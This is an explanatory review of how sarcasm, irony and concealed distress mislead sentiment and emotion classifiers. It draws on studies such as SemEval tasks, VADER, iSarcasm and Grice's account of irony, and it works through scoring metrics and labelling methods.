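# Irony, sarcasm and concealed distress in online text: why emotion classifiers misread what users mean

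## What emotion classifiers measure and how they are scored

An emotion classifier is a program that labels a piece of text by feeling or degree of feeling, for example as positive or negative, angry or joyful, or mildly or severely distressed. Companies run these programs on product reviews. Public health researchers run them on social media posts to study loneliness and depression, and some hope to identify individuals at risk of suicide. All these uses depend on the words of a text being a fair guide to the person who wrote it. Often they are, but people also joke, exaggerate, say the opposite of what they mean and hide how they feel.

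*SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which research teams ran their classifiers on the same set of messages. It quotes the tweet "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday", in which human annotators marked the word "Thanks" as positive but the tweet as a whole as negative. A program that counts emotional words would score the tweet as positive, because "Thanks" is the only emotional word in it. Human readers know that most people would rather not work on a Sunday, so the thanks can hardly be sincere. Most of the competing systems did much worse on sarcastic tweets than on ordinary ones.

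### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Calling that tweet positive is an error, but the kind of error depends on which emotion the label is meant to describe. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, uses an imagined author named Sara to distinguish what she is feeling, what emotion she is trying to convey, and what somebody else, Li, thinks she is feeling. These are the felt, expressed and perceived emotions. For the Sunday tweet, all three are probably annoyance if the reader gets the joke, but a reader who misses it perceives gratitude. If someone spends a party close to tears and afterwards posts a cheerful note about it, a reader who perceives cheerfulness has understood the post correctly but is wrong about how the person felt.

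In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) measured how often the emotion a post expresses differs from the one its writer felt. They collected 7,200 posts, each with text and a picture, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. The writers labelled both the emotion they had felt at the event behind the post and the emotion the post expressed. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, averaged over six emotions. The figure was 2% for posts expressing joy and 15% for those expressing disgust. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt and seldom added ones they had not. The 10% figure may well be too low for concealed distress, since people had volunteered to show these posts to researchers. The writers' own labels are also uncertain, because they rely on memory and, as Mohammad points out, people cannot fully determine even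 their own emotional state.

Most training data record perceived emotion, because it is easier to hire outside readers than to reach authors. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a later competition, defines its target as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". Annotators rated each emotion in a text from 0 (absent) to 3 (high), and an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators chose it and the average rating exceeded 0.5. If two of five annotators rate a text's sadness as 1 and the others rate it as 0, the average is 0.4 and sadness is recorded as absent. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, went further by asking paid volunteers to rate emotional words with the score that "most other people" would choose, and built their word list from those ratings.

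People who use emotion classifiers often take the output as a description of what the author feels. Hutto and Gilbert mention studies that used an older word list, LIWC, to predict the onset of depression from social media posts and to measure national happiness from Facebook updates. Treating perceived emotion as felt emotion does limited harm in a product review, where the two seldom differ much, and errors about individuals may matter less in a trend drawn from thousands of posts. It is much more harmful when the question is whether a particular person needs help. Mohammad advises against claiming that such systems can determine anyone's emotional state, and says that at best they capture what a person is trying to convey or what others perceive.

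### Terms for feelings and for ways of disguising them

Polarity is whether a text expresses positive, negative or neutral feeling. The Sunday tweet has negative polarity. Intensity is how strong that feeling is, and for distress it means severity. Calling food "exceptional" is stronger praise than calling it "okay", but a list that only sorts words into good and bad gives both words the same score. An emotion category names the feeling. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I am furious about the delay", which has negative polarity and belongs under anger.

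Verbal irony is saying something while meaning something different, often the opposite, and expecting the audience to notice, as when someone praises the weather during a downpour. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises someone or something. In the Sunday tweet, the target is the manager. Many datasets use "sarcasm" for all verbal irony. Song and colleagues count "Sure, I just love getting stuck in traffic for hours" as sarcastic, though it blames nobody in particular.

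Masking is hiding or playing down distress, as when a person who has cried all evening answers a friend with "I'm fine, just tired". Someone speaking ironically wants the audience to see through the words, while someone masking hopes they won't. A reader who misses irony has misread what the text expresses, but a reader taken in by masking has read the text correctly, and it may contain no evidence of the distress.

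### How a classifier reaches an answer

The simplest method looks words up in a list. For VADER, Hutto and Gilbert gathered more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations, had ten people rate each from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500 on which the raters agreed well enough. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the scores. Exclamation marks and capitals increase the intensity, adverbs such as "extremely" or "marginally" increase or decrease it, "but" gives more weight to what follows it, and a negation among the three preceding words reverses the sign.

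Take "The book was not very good." The only word with a score is "good", at 1.9. The exact adjustments are in the program's code, published by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. "Very" adds 0.293, which makes 2.193. "Not" multiplies the result by −0.74, which makes −1.62. (The multiplier is smaller than 1 in size, so negated praise counts for less than outright blame.) With no other emotional words to add, the total s is −1.62, and a last step squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

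score = s / √(s² + 15) = −1.62 / √(2.63 + 15) = −0.39

Anything below −0.05 counts as negative and anything above +0.05 as positive, so the sentence comes out negative, as it should.

The same rules can go wrong on a post that makes light of a bad day. *Sample usage for sentiment*, a demonstration page for the NLTK programming toolkit, which includes VADER, has the test sentence "Today kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol". VADER gives it a clearly positive score of +0.52. The "but" rule halves the weight of "sux" and raises that of "lol" by half, so "lol" outweighs "sux". The exclamation mark belongs to the complaint, but VADER adds its weight to the positive total because that total is already larger. Someone who really is fine and someone brushing off a miserable day would get the same score for those words. As for sarcasm, the code has a list of seven fixed idioms that scores "yeah right"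 at −2, but Song and colleagues use that phrase to illustrate ambiguity, since it can also be sincere agreement.

A trained model takes its word values from labelled examples instead. In *Evolving techniques in sentiment analysis*, Kumar, Khan and Chang (2025) describe the usual steps of cleaning the text, turning it into numerical features and fitting a model that links features to labels. Cleaning often removes punctuation and symbols, some of which writers use to signal a joke. NLTK includes a small example, a classifier that separates subjective from objective sentences. It is trained on 160 labelled sentences, marks words affected by a negation and uses 83 frequent words as features. Its method, naive Bayes, estimates how likely each word is under each label, treats the words as independent of one another, and picks the label that makes the new sentence most probable. The classifier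 correctly labels 80% of 40 sentences held back from training.

With polarity labels, the same procedure gives a sentiment classifier. If most training posts containing "thanks" are positive, the model learns to treat the word as a positive sign and would misclassify the Sunday tweet. Transformer models, which Kumar and colleagues date to 2018, represent each word based on the words around it. They can in principle learn to distinguish thanks for a Sunday shift from thanks for a present, provided that the training data contain such cases, correctly labelled.

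A large language model (LLM) can classify a post from instructions alone. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots of social media posts and definitions of 27 emotions. The models could also answer "neutral" or "unrecognizable". The instructions mirrored those for human annotators, and each model answered by generating a list of emotions. An LLM has no table of word scores to inspect. It classifies the Sunday tweet using patterns learned from its training text, which will have included many complaints about work, some of them sarcastic.

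The distinction between trained models and LLMs has blurred. The team that came first in most languages in the main track of the 2025 competition combined several LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It gave two smaller ones extra training on the task and merged the answers by voting and other statistical methods. Researchers can also instruct an LLM to identify what the author feels rather than how the post sounds, but the model still has only the post as evidence.

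### Precision, recall and agreement

To score a classifier, researchers compare its answers with labels that they treat as correct. Suppose that a classifier looks for authors in distress among 100 posts, with these invented results:

| | Author in distress | Author not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alert | 15 | 10 |
| Classifier raises no alert | 5 | 70 |

The 10 alerts for people who are not in distress are false positives, and the 5 missed cases are false negatives. Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of people in distress whom the classifier finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

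F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

Accuracy would look better, since 85 of the 100 answers are right. But a program that never raised an alert would be 80% accurate on these posts and miss everyone in distress. F1 can mislead too, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A classifier that raised no false alerts but missed 10 of the 20 people in distress would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50. Its F1 would also be 0.67, though few people running a crisis service would call the two classifiers equally good. Precision tends to fall when distress is rarer than the one in five assumed here.

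Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. In the invented example, the F1 for "not in distress" is 0.90, so the macro average is 0.78. The program that never raises an alert gets 0 for distress and 0.89 for its absence. Its average of 0.44 reflects its failure better than its 80% accuracy does. Macro averages can still hide a weak score in one category behind a strong score in another. It is also useful to check which categories were averaged, since Rosenthal and colleagues included positive and negative but left out neutral. For intensity, Muhammad and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which reaches 1 when the system's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human ratings.

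Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the table, p is 0.85. The classifier raises an alert for 25% of posts and 20% of authors are in distress, so c is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. When Li and colleagues compared authors' own labels with those of outside readers and of LLMs, the kappas for individual emotions ranged from 0 to 0.45.

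None of these measures reflects where the "correct" labels came from. Hutto and Gilbert used the average rating of 20 readers as the correct answer for each tweet, without asking the people who wrote the tweets. They report an F1 of 0.96 for VADER, against 0.84 for individual human raters. This means VADER came closer to the average reader than single readers did, not that it understands feelings better than people do.

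In the 2025 competition, where readers again supplied the labels, the best macro-averaged F1 for English was 0.82. Bagdon and colleagues scored models against authors' labels for the emotion expressed. A model they had trained on such posts got 0.51, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small 2025 LLM that also handles images, got 0.49. The posts and tasks differed, and the competition winners used much larger models, so the labels cannot account for the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the 0.82 could easily mistake it for a measure of how well models identify what people feel.

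## How sarcasm and irony mislead a sentiment score

Sarcasm can give a sentiment score the wrong polarity, the wrong intensity or both. Finding the sarcastic posts and changing the sign of their scores corrects only some of these errors. Rosenthal and colleagues write that sarcasm means "the message polarity should be flipped", and this works for the tweet that thanks a manager for a Sunday shift. For many other sarcastic posts, it gives a wrong score, sometimes a worse one than the original. The reasons depend on how irony works, which philosophers and linguists have argued about since at least the 1970s.

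### What a reader must know to recognise irony

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity with rules, or maxims, that speakers normally follow, such as "Do not say what you believe to be false". A speaker who breaks this maxim quietly, as in masking, may well deceive the listener. A speaker can also flout it, which means breaking it so blatantly that nobody could suspect an attempt to deceive. The listener then assumes that the speaker is still cooperating, and so looks for another meaning.

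In Grice's example, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A says to people who know this, "X is a fine friend". They can see that A doesn't believe it, and they know A is aware that they can see this. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something else, presumably something closely related to the words. The most obvious candidate is the negation, that X is not a fine friend.

Grice lists what a listener uses to work this out: the meaning of the words and whom they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that speaker and listener share all of this. A post often provides little more than the words. General knowledge is enough to understand the Sunday tweet, but understanding A's remark requires knowing what X did. Someone who saw that remark online without knowing A or X would reasonably take it as praise.

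Grice's account explains how a listener gets to the opposite meaning, but it is less clear about why anyone would say the opposite of what they mean. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, offered a different explanation, based on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. On their view, an ironic speaker mentions a thought in something like this way, echoing it to show what they think of it. In their later definition, quoted in Giora's *On Irony and Negation* (1995), the speaker "dissociates herself from the opinion echoed with accompanying ridicule or scorn". Someone who says "What a lovely party!" at a dreary party is ridiculing the idea that anybody could think so.

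A reader therefore has to recognise that the words represent a view the writer rejects. It helps to know whose view it is, but that can be hard to find out. Yus (2016) quotes Sperber and Wilson's remark that the source may be an actual utterance or a thought, real or imagined, and may belong to one person or have "a vaguer origin". The Sunday tweet could be echoing the general idea that employees should be grateful for their hours, even if nobody had said so beforehand.

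Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, objected to the echo account and proposed that an ironic speaker pretends to be "an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience" and intends the real audience to see through the pretense. The real audience then learns what the speaker thinks of the injudicious person, of anyone who would believe that person, and of the words themselves.

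*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collects tweets that the writers themselves considered sarcastic. One dismisses a video as a conspiracy and adds that people have been faking moon landings for years. The writer was playing a conspiracy theorist, but a reader has to know that the writer is not one to see this, since a sincere conspiracy theorist could have posted exactly the same words. A classifier that takes the words at face value misreads the tweet in the same way as a reader who doesn't know the writer is being ironic.

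Wilson notes in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (2006) that some researchers regard echo and pretence as impossible to tell apart, and that others have combined them. For sentiment scoring, the difference between these two accounts matters less than how both differ from Grice's. On Grice's account, irony conveys the contradictory of the literal words, so changing the sign of the score is a natural way to imitate it. On the other two, irony conveys an attitude to a view or a person, so the sign depends on that attitude, and the literal words may be a poor guide to it. Yus argues that an adequate account must also include the speaker's feelings and emotions, which are what an emotion classifier is supposed to find.

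### What writing removes, and what writers add

In conversation, a flat voice or a raised eyebrow can signal sarcasm, and the people present can usually see what the remark is about. Writing removes the voice and the face, and often the shared situation, and writers tend to underestimate the loss. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) report five experiments in which people overestimated how effectively they could communicate by e-mail. The last two experiments suggested that the cause was egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A writer who intends a sentence sarcastically "hears" it that way and finds it hard to imagine reading it without that tone, so the writer has little reason to add a clue.

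*You're Joking* (Association for Psychological Science, 2016) describes three studies from Chatham University in which people often took a friendly joke as openly negative, or missed the sarcasm and took a caustic remark as praise. In the first case, the reader noticed that something was off about the words but misjudged the attitude behind them, as would a classifier that treated all sarcasm as hostile.

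The recipient of an e-mail usually knows the sender, but readers of a social media post may not. Cortis and Davis (2021), in *Over a decade of social opinion mining*, a review of 485 studies, point out that short social media posts contain little context and assume a good deal of unstated knowledge. A tweet may also be separated from the conversation that prompted it. Both problems affect human readers too, but a regular follower knows something about the writer's habits and opinions, while a classifier typically receives one post at a time.

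Some writers do mark their sarcasm, with hashtags such as #sarcasm, #not and #yeahright on Twitter, or "/s" at the end of a Reddit comment. Cortis and Davis mention that emoticons and irregular capitals can also carry an important part of a post's meaning. According to *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?* (Maynard and Greenwood, 2014), sarcastic writers tend to prefer a strong word such as "excellent" to a mild one such as "good". They may also attach a swear word to the praise, or put a word like "brilliant" next to something people dislike, such as rain or a delay.

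Several of these signs make a word-list score less accurate. VADER's rules for capitals and exclamation marks give "GREAT, another Monday!!!" a more positive score than "Great, another Monday", although a human reader would be more likely to suspect sarcasm in the first version. Choosing "excellent" over "good" also raises the score, because the list rates the stronger word higher.

Even a hashtag such as #irony does not always mark verbal irony. Maynard and Greenwood collected 257 tweets with #irony and found clear verbal irony in only two. About a quarter described ironic situations, such as a person in a tracksuit walking into a bakery. In most of the rest, nobody could tell from the tweet alone what the irony was supposed to be.

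A program also has to split hashtags into words, or it will treat #notreally as a single unknown word instead of "not" and "really". Maynard and Greenwood wrote a tool that does this with 98% precision and 96% recall, measured over the separate words in 2,010 hashtags. One of its errors was to split #greatstart into "greats" and "tart", which removes the only positive word.

The bigger problem is that most sarcasm probably has no such label. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* contains #sarcasm, #sarcastic or the other hashtags that researchers have commonly used to find it. The volunteers who supplied the tweets may not be typical of Twitter users, but Maynard and Greenwood also found no marker on many of the 91 sarcastic sentences in a random sample of 400 tweets. Oprea and Magdy suggest that tagged sarcasm may be a particular kind that readers would miss without the tag. Tests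 on tagged tweets, including most of those described below, may therefore poorly predict how a classifier would do on sarcasm in general.

### Six categories of ironic speech

A linguist working with Oprea and Magdy sorted the 777 tweets into six categories. Each tweet's writer had explained the sarcasm and restated the message in plain terms. The examples here are paraphrases.

| Category | Tweets | What the tweet says | What the writer meant |
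|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 324 | Thank you for being so entertaining at your book signing | You embarrassed me in front of a large audience and I am angry |
| Irony | 245 | Staring into the fridge and never choosing anything is a cool way to diet | I can never decide what to eat |
| Satire | 82 | The video is a conspiracy, like the moon landings | The video is real, and so were the moon landings |
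| Understatement | 12 | He still made 5,000, which will do him for a while | He missed out on 295,000 |
| Overstatement | 64 | The worst part of quitting smoking is meeting old schoolmates at the vape shop | That is one of the easier parts |
| Rhetorical question | 50 | Do all your drivers take a course in tailgating? | Please ask your drivers not to tailgate |

The categories describe how the words relate to the facts and to the person addressed. Oprea and Magdy did not label polarity or intensity, but comparing the two versions gives a fair idea of how each changes.

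Sarcasm, in the narrow sense used here, contradicts the facts and criticises somebody. In the classic example, the book-signing tweet, strongly positive thanks express strong anger, so reversing the sign of the sentiment score makes it roughly right.

Irony also contradicts the facts, but without obviously criticising the person addressed. The word "cool" makes the fridge tweet score as positive. If the tweet expresses any sentiment, it is negative, but reversing the score would probably overstate it, since the writer was making fun of a common kind of indecision and does not seem to have been upset. "Neutral" would be a defensible label.

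In satire, a writer appears to support somebody they disagree with. Taken literally, words such as "conspiracy" and "faked" in the example express distrust of the people who made the video, but the writer's scorn is for people who believe in conspiracies. Both readings are negative, but they have different targets. Reversing the score would indicate approval, and there is hardly any in what the writer means. Mistaking the target would be especially awkward for a company or a campaign that wanted to know whom people were criticising.

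Understatement normally preserves polarity but lowers intensity. In Grice's example, someone says that a man who has broken up all the furniture was "a little intoxicated". The remark is already unfavourable, so the score only needs to be more negative. The gambling tweet sounds content with the 5,000, but the writer explained that it played down the devastation of losing out on far more, so both the sign and the strength are wrong. The whole dataset has only 12 examples of understatement, so a model trained on it would have little chance to learn either pattern.

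Overstatement, by contrast, makes a feeling sound stronger than it is. In the vape shop complaint, "the worst part" is meeting old schoolmates, which is only a small embarrassment. The score should move towards zero but stay negative, because changing its sign would misread the complaint as enthusiasm for the shop.

A rhetorical question may contain no emotional words. A word list gives the tailgating tweet a score of zero, so reversing the sign to account for irony still gives zero, although the writer was complaining. A word list can also fail when irony is combined with metaphor. Grice imagines someone saying "You are the cream in my coffee" ironically. The listener must first interpret the metaphor as "You are my pride and joy" and then reverse it to reach "You are my bane". A program that looked for the opposite of "cream" would not find that meaning.

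Sarcasm and irony account for 73% of the tweets, and for these, reversing the sign of the sentiment score is at least a reasonable first guess. The other 208 tweets are harder to correct by rule. A single linguist drew the boundaries between categories, so they are not exact, but the examples still show that knowing a tweet is ironic is not enough to determine its score.

### Which words the sarcasm applies to

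Even when a program should reverse the sentiment of a sarcastic text, it has to know which part to reverse. Maynard and Greenwood call this the scope of sarcasm. Their example begins "I am not happy that I woke up at 5:15 this morning" and ends with the hashtags #greatstart and #sarcasm.

"Happy" is positive, and "not" makes it negative. If the program now sees #sarcasm and reverses the result, "not happy" becomes positive, so the writer appears to have enjoyed getting up. In fact the first part of the tweet is sincere. Only #greatstart is sarcastic:

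| Treatment | "not happy" | #greatstart |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sarcasm | negative | positive |
| Reverse everything | positive | negative |
| Reverse only what is sarcastic | negative | negative |

The first two treatments each get one part wrong. Only the third makes the tweet consistent, with a writer who is unhappy about the hour and says so twice. The tool that split #greatstart into "greats" and "tart" would have missed the positive hashtag. That would have left only "not happy", and reversing it gives the wrong answer.

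A hashtag's position does not reliably show which words it applies to. In "You are really mature", followed by #lying and #sarcasm, the #sarcasm applies to the sentence, not to the #lying beside it. Using two markers can also mislead a program that reverses the polarity once for each hashtag. Another tweet declares the writer's love of living with a seven-year-old and adds both #NotReally and #sarcasm. The two reversals would cancel out, and the program would classify the tweet as positive.

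Some sarcastic statements have no clear opposite. The tweet "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway", tagged #sarcasm, expresses annoyance about a missed breakfast. Read literally, it expresses indifference, and the opposite of indifference could be almost anything. The echo account fits this tweet better than Grice's does, because the writer is repeating what people say to console themselves while making it plain that the consolation has failed.

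Maynard and Greenwood wrote rules for such cases. If a tweet has one sarcasm hashtag and its text is positive or neutral, the program makes it negative. Two sarcasm hashtags count as one. Sometimes a positive hashtag comes before a sarcasm marker, as when someone tweets about going to the dentist and adds #great #notreally. The program then reverses the hashtag's sentiment and applies the result to the text, unless the text is already negative.

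These rules would correctly leave "not happy" alone and make the breakfast tweet negative, because they only change scores from positive to negative. If somebody posts a picture of a friend's perfect cake with the words "You are a terrible baker" and #sarcasm, the rules would leave the tweet negative, though it is a compliment. Friendly insults of this kind were rare in the tweets that Maynard and Greenwood studied, so the omission caused few errors. It could cause more among friends who habitually tease one another.

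### How much accuracy sarcasm cost

To measure the effect, Maynard and Greenwood took 134 tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm and labelled their sentences by hand. Of the 266 sentences, 68 expressed an opinion, and 62 of those opinions were negative. They then ran two versions of their sentiment program, which, much like VADER, uses a word list with adjustments for negation and emphasis. The version without sarcasm rules assigned the correct polarity to 27% of the opinions it detected, and the version with them did so for 77%.

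The improvement is large but was measured on a small number of opinions. The reported precision and recall imply that the program correctly detected 44 opinions, of which it labelled 12 correctly without the rules and 34 with them. It missed more than a third of the opinions in the tweets, so with the rules it found and correctly labelled about half of the total.

A much simpler program that called every opinion negative would probably have done better. It would have been right 91% of the time, since 62 of the 68 opinions were negative. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring sarcasm makes a sentiment score less accurate, but it is weaker evidence for the particular rules, because nearly any method that leaned towards negative would have scored well on these tweets.

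With the rules, the program assigned the correct polarity to 80% of the opinions it detected in the random sample of 400 tweets. Two human annotators agreed on polarity in 87.5% of cases, so there was little room for improvement. But Maynard and Greenwood did not report the program's accuracy on this sample without the rules, and they did not yet handle sarcasm without a hashtag, so it is hard to say how much the rules would help on an ordinary stream of tweets.

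In the 2014 competition, Rosenthal and colleagues mixed sarcastic tweets with the other test messages without saying which were which. The leading system on ordinary tweets, TeamX from Fuji Xerox, had a macro-averaged F1 score of 70.96 out of 100 on those tweets but 56.50 on sarcastic ones. The runner-up, coooolll from the Harbin Institute of Technology, fell from 70.14 to 46.66. The ten highest-ranked systems lost from about 10 to 23 points.

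Unfamiliar text cannot be the whole explanation, because the same systems were trained on tweets but did nearly as well or better on sentences from the blogging site LiveJournal. TeamX scored 69.44 on those sentences and coooolll scored 72.90.

In a separate part of the competition, systems judged the sentiment of marked words and phrases inside a message, with the context available. The best system, NRC-Canada, scored 86.63 on ordinary tweets and 77.13 on sarcastic ones, a smaller drop than most of the leading systems had on whole messages. In the sarcastic tweets, 82 of the 124 marked phrases were positive, but more of the messages were negative than positive. This may be why whole messages were harder, since a system could judge most of the phrases correctly and still get the sentiment of the message wrong.

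The sarcastic test set contained only 86 tweets, which makes the individual scores unreliable. For a simple percentage near 50, the margin of error with so few tweets is about ten points either way, and an F1 score is unlikely to be much more stable. Having many teams does not reduce this uncertainty, because they were all scored on the same 86 tweets. The sarcastic and ordinary test sets also had different mixes of labels, which affects F1. In the ordinary set, positive messages outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one. The drop for coooolll is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ranking of the systems on sarcasm is unreliable.

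The labels may also be unreliable. Rosenthal and colleagues hid the #sarcasm hashtag from the annotators, who labelled 33 of the 86 tweets positive, 40 negative and 13 neutral. The positive share is surprisingly high compared with Maynard and Greenwood's set, where only 6 of 68 opinions were positive. The two groups chose their tweets differently, so the proportions need not match, but some annotators may have missed the sarcasm, as the e-mail readers did. Where that happened, a system that made the same mistake would have been marked correct, and sarcasm would harm performance more than the scores suggest.

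Both of these studies asked only whether a message was positive, negative or neutral. Ghosh, Li and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 11*, ran a competition that also tested intensity. Readers rated tweets from −5, for disgust or extreme discontent, to +5, for obvious joy or extreme pleasure, according to what the author presumably meant. The 4,000 test tweets had these average ratings:

| Kind of tweet | Number | Average rating |
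|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1,200 | −2.02 |
| Irony | 800 | −1.87 |
| Metaphor | 800 | −0.77 |
| Other | 1,200 | −0.26 |

The kinds are approximate, because Ghosh and colleagues sorted the tweets by the search terms that found them. Still, the sarcastic tweets were clearly more negative than ordinary ones, though only moderately so on average. Someone who calls a delay "absolutely wonderful" may be only mildly irritated. A program that reversed the praise at full strength would often score such a tweet as too negative.

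One of the two measures in the competition was cosine similarity, which treats the human ratings h and the system's scores s as two lists of numbers and compares their directions:

cosine = Σhs / (√Σh² × √Σs²)

A value of 1 means that one list is a positive multiple of the other, so Ghosh and colleagues are not quite right that only identical scores achieve it. If the human ratings for three tweets are −4, −2 and 2, a system that gives −2, −1 and 1 also gets a cosine of 1, though it has halved every intensity. The other measure, mean squared error, reflects the difference. The errors are 2, 1 and 1, their squares are 4, 1 and 1, and the average of the squares is 2, whereas a perfect system would get 0.

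The winning system, from team CLaC, had a cosine similarity of 0.758 and a mean squared error of 2.117, so its scores were typically off by about 1.5 points (the square root of 2.117) on the eleven-point scale. The best of three simple baselines had a cosine similarity of 0.547 and a mean squared error of 4.065. Systems had clearly improved on counting words, but an error of 1.5 points is large when the average sarcastic tweet is only 2 points below neutral.

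Ghosh and colleagues report that most teams did well on sarcasm and irony and had more trouble with metaphor and ordinary tweets. The conditions were much easier than those behind the 2014 result, which seems to show the reverse. The training data consisted largely of sarcastic and ironic tweets with negative ratings, and the hashtags remained in the text. A system could learn that #sarcasm usually goes with a score of about −2 without interpreting individual tweets. One entry that excelled on ordinary tweets did poorly on figurative ones, and Ghosh and colleagues concluded that a good system must avoid treating every tweet as figurative.

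All these systems came before transformer models and LLMs, so their scores don't show how much of the gap between literal and sarcastic text remains for a model from 2025 or 2026. An LLM has far more background knowledge than a word list, and background knowledge is one of the things Grice's listener needs. That knowledge should help most with posts about Sunday shifts, dentists and delays, where the facts that expose the sarcasm are widely known.

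The plain versions in *iSarcasm* would permit a fairer test than the one in 2014. Researchers could give a model each sarcastic tweet and its plain counterpart separately and compare the two scores. Since both versions carry the same message, a difference in scores could not come from a change of topic or from a different mix of positive and negative posts. However, the plain version sometimes includes facts that the original leaves out, and a model could misread the original without them even if it were good at recognising sarcasm. In the book-signing tweet, the writer warmly thanks the author and mentions having caught a flight. Only someone who had been at the signing would know that the author had accused the writer of lying about that flight.

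## Who labels the training data, and how often readers misjudge authors

The book-signing tweet counts as sarcastic because its author told Oprea and Magdy that it was. An outside reader might well have labelled it sincere, and a classifier trained on that label would have learned to treat such thanks as sincere. Researchers can rely on tags such as #sarcasm that authors added when they posted, pay outside readers to label posts, or ask the authors afterwards. Each method introduces different errors, which affect both what a model learns and what its test score means.

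### Tags that authors add themselves

Sarcasm tags are easy to collect. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used the "/s" tag to find 1.3 million sarcastic comments among 533 million on Reddit. They kept only comments by people who had already used the tag, because people who don't know the convention leave all their sarcasm unmarked. They also dropped replies to sarcastic comments, because people often join in a joke without tagging it.

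To check the labels, they read 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments in context. In the tagged sample, 1.0% used "/s" for something other than sarcasm, and 2.0% of the untagged sample was clearly sarcastic. Only 0.25% of all comments had a tag, so if 2% of the untagged comments are sarcastic, the collection contains nearly 11 million of them, about eight for every tagged one. This estimate rests on ten comments, so the true figure could easily be half as large, but even then most of the sarcastic comments would have the wrong label.

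Khodak and colleagues point out that some authors leave out the sarcasm tag because they think their sarcasm is obvious, which depends on whom they are talking to. The omissions are therefore not random. In a sample from July 2014, 0.927% of Reddit authors used a sarcasm tag, compared with 0.002% of Twitter authors. Khodak and colleagues suggest that Reddit users need tags more because they are mostly anonymous and share little context.

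A tag can also be part of the message, as in Oprea and Magdy's example "#sarcasm annoys me!", which is a sincere complaint. Researchers usually delete the tags before training, since a model could otherwise just look for them, but this can change what a tweet conveys. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) reports that hashtags naming an emotion usually intensify the emotion a tweet conveys. The shortened tweet may therefore be milder than the one its author labelled, and a sarcastic tweet may no longer be recognisable as sarcasm without its #sarcasm.

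### When readers and tags disagree

A dataset that Ellen Riloff and colleagues released in 2013 allows a direct comparison. They collected 1,600 tweets with #sarcasm or #sarcastic and 1,600 without, removed the tags, and had three readers label each tweet, with the majority deciding. Oprea and Magdy later retrieved the 1,832 tweets that were still on Twitter and compared the labels with the original tags:

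| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author used a tag | 345 | 486 |
| Author used no tag | 26 | 975 |

Readers labeled 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. The table doesn't show whether the readers or the hashtags were right. Some of the hashtags probably named a topic rather than marking sarcasm, but the readers judged the tweets without the hashtag, a clue the author had thought worth adding. Readers probably missed a good deal of real sarcasm, given the low error rate for "/s", although hashtags are a less reliable sign of sarcasm because people often use them as words in a sentence.

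How readers label sarcasm also depends on who they are. Oprea and Magdy mention a study in which Indian linguists relabelled the Riloff tweets. The Indian readers disagreed with American readers more than readers of the same nationality disagreed with each other. In *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) found that age, country and being a native speaker of English all significantly influenced whether sarcasm came across.

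Another experiment could be read as showing that hashtag labels and reader labels capture quite different things. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) tried to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic from its author's earlier tweets alone. With hashtag labels, their best model had an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a model that used the tweet itself. With reader labels, on 701 tweets from the Riloff dataset, the best F1 was 0.546. When they relabelled those 701 tweets by hashtag, it rose to 0.827. They concluded that an author's history predicts what the author intends but not what readers perceive.

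The rise in F1 from 0.546 with reader labels to 0.827 with hashtag labels is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 701 tweets, 58% had a tag, but readers called only 27% sarcastic. If F1 refers to the sarcastic label, a program that called every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.73 with the hashtag labels and 0.43 with the reader labels, so using author history improved on that baseline by about 0.1 in both cases. The test set contained only 62 tweets. The 0.922 is more convincing because it comes from a dataset of 27,177 tweets, but the model may have learned which people tend to use the tag rather than when they are sarcastic.

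### Asking authors about their own tweets

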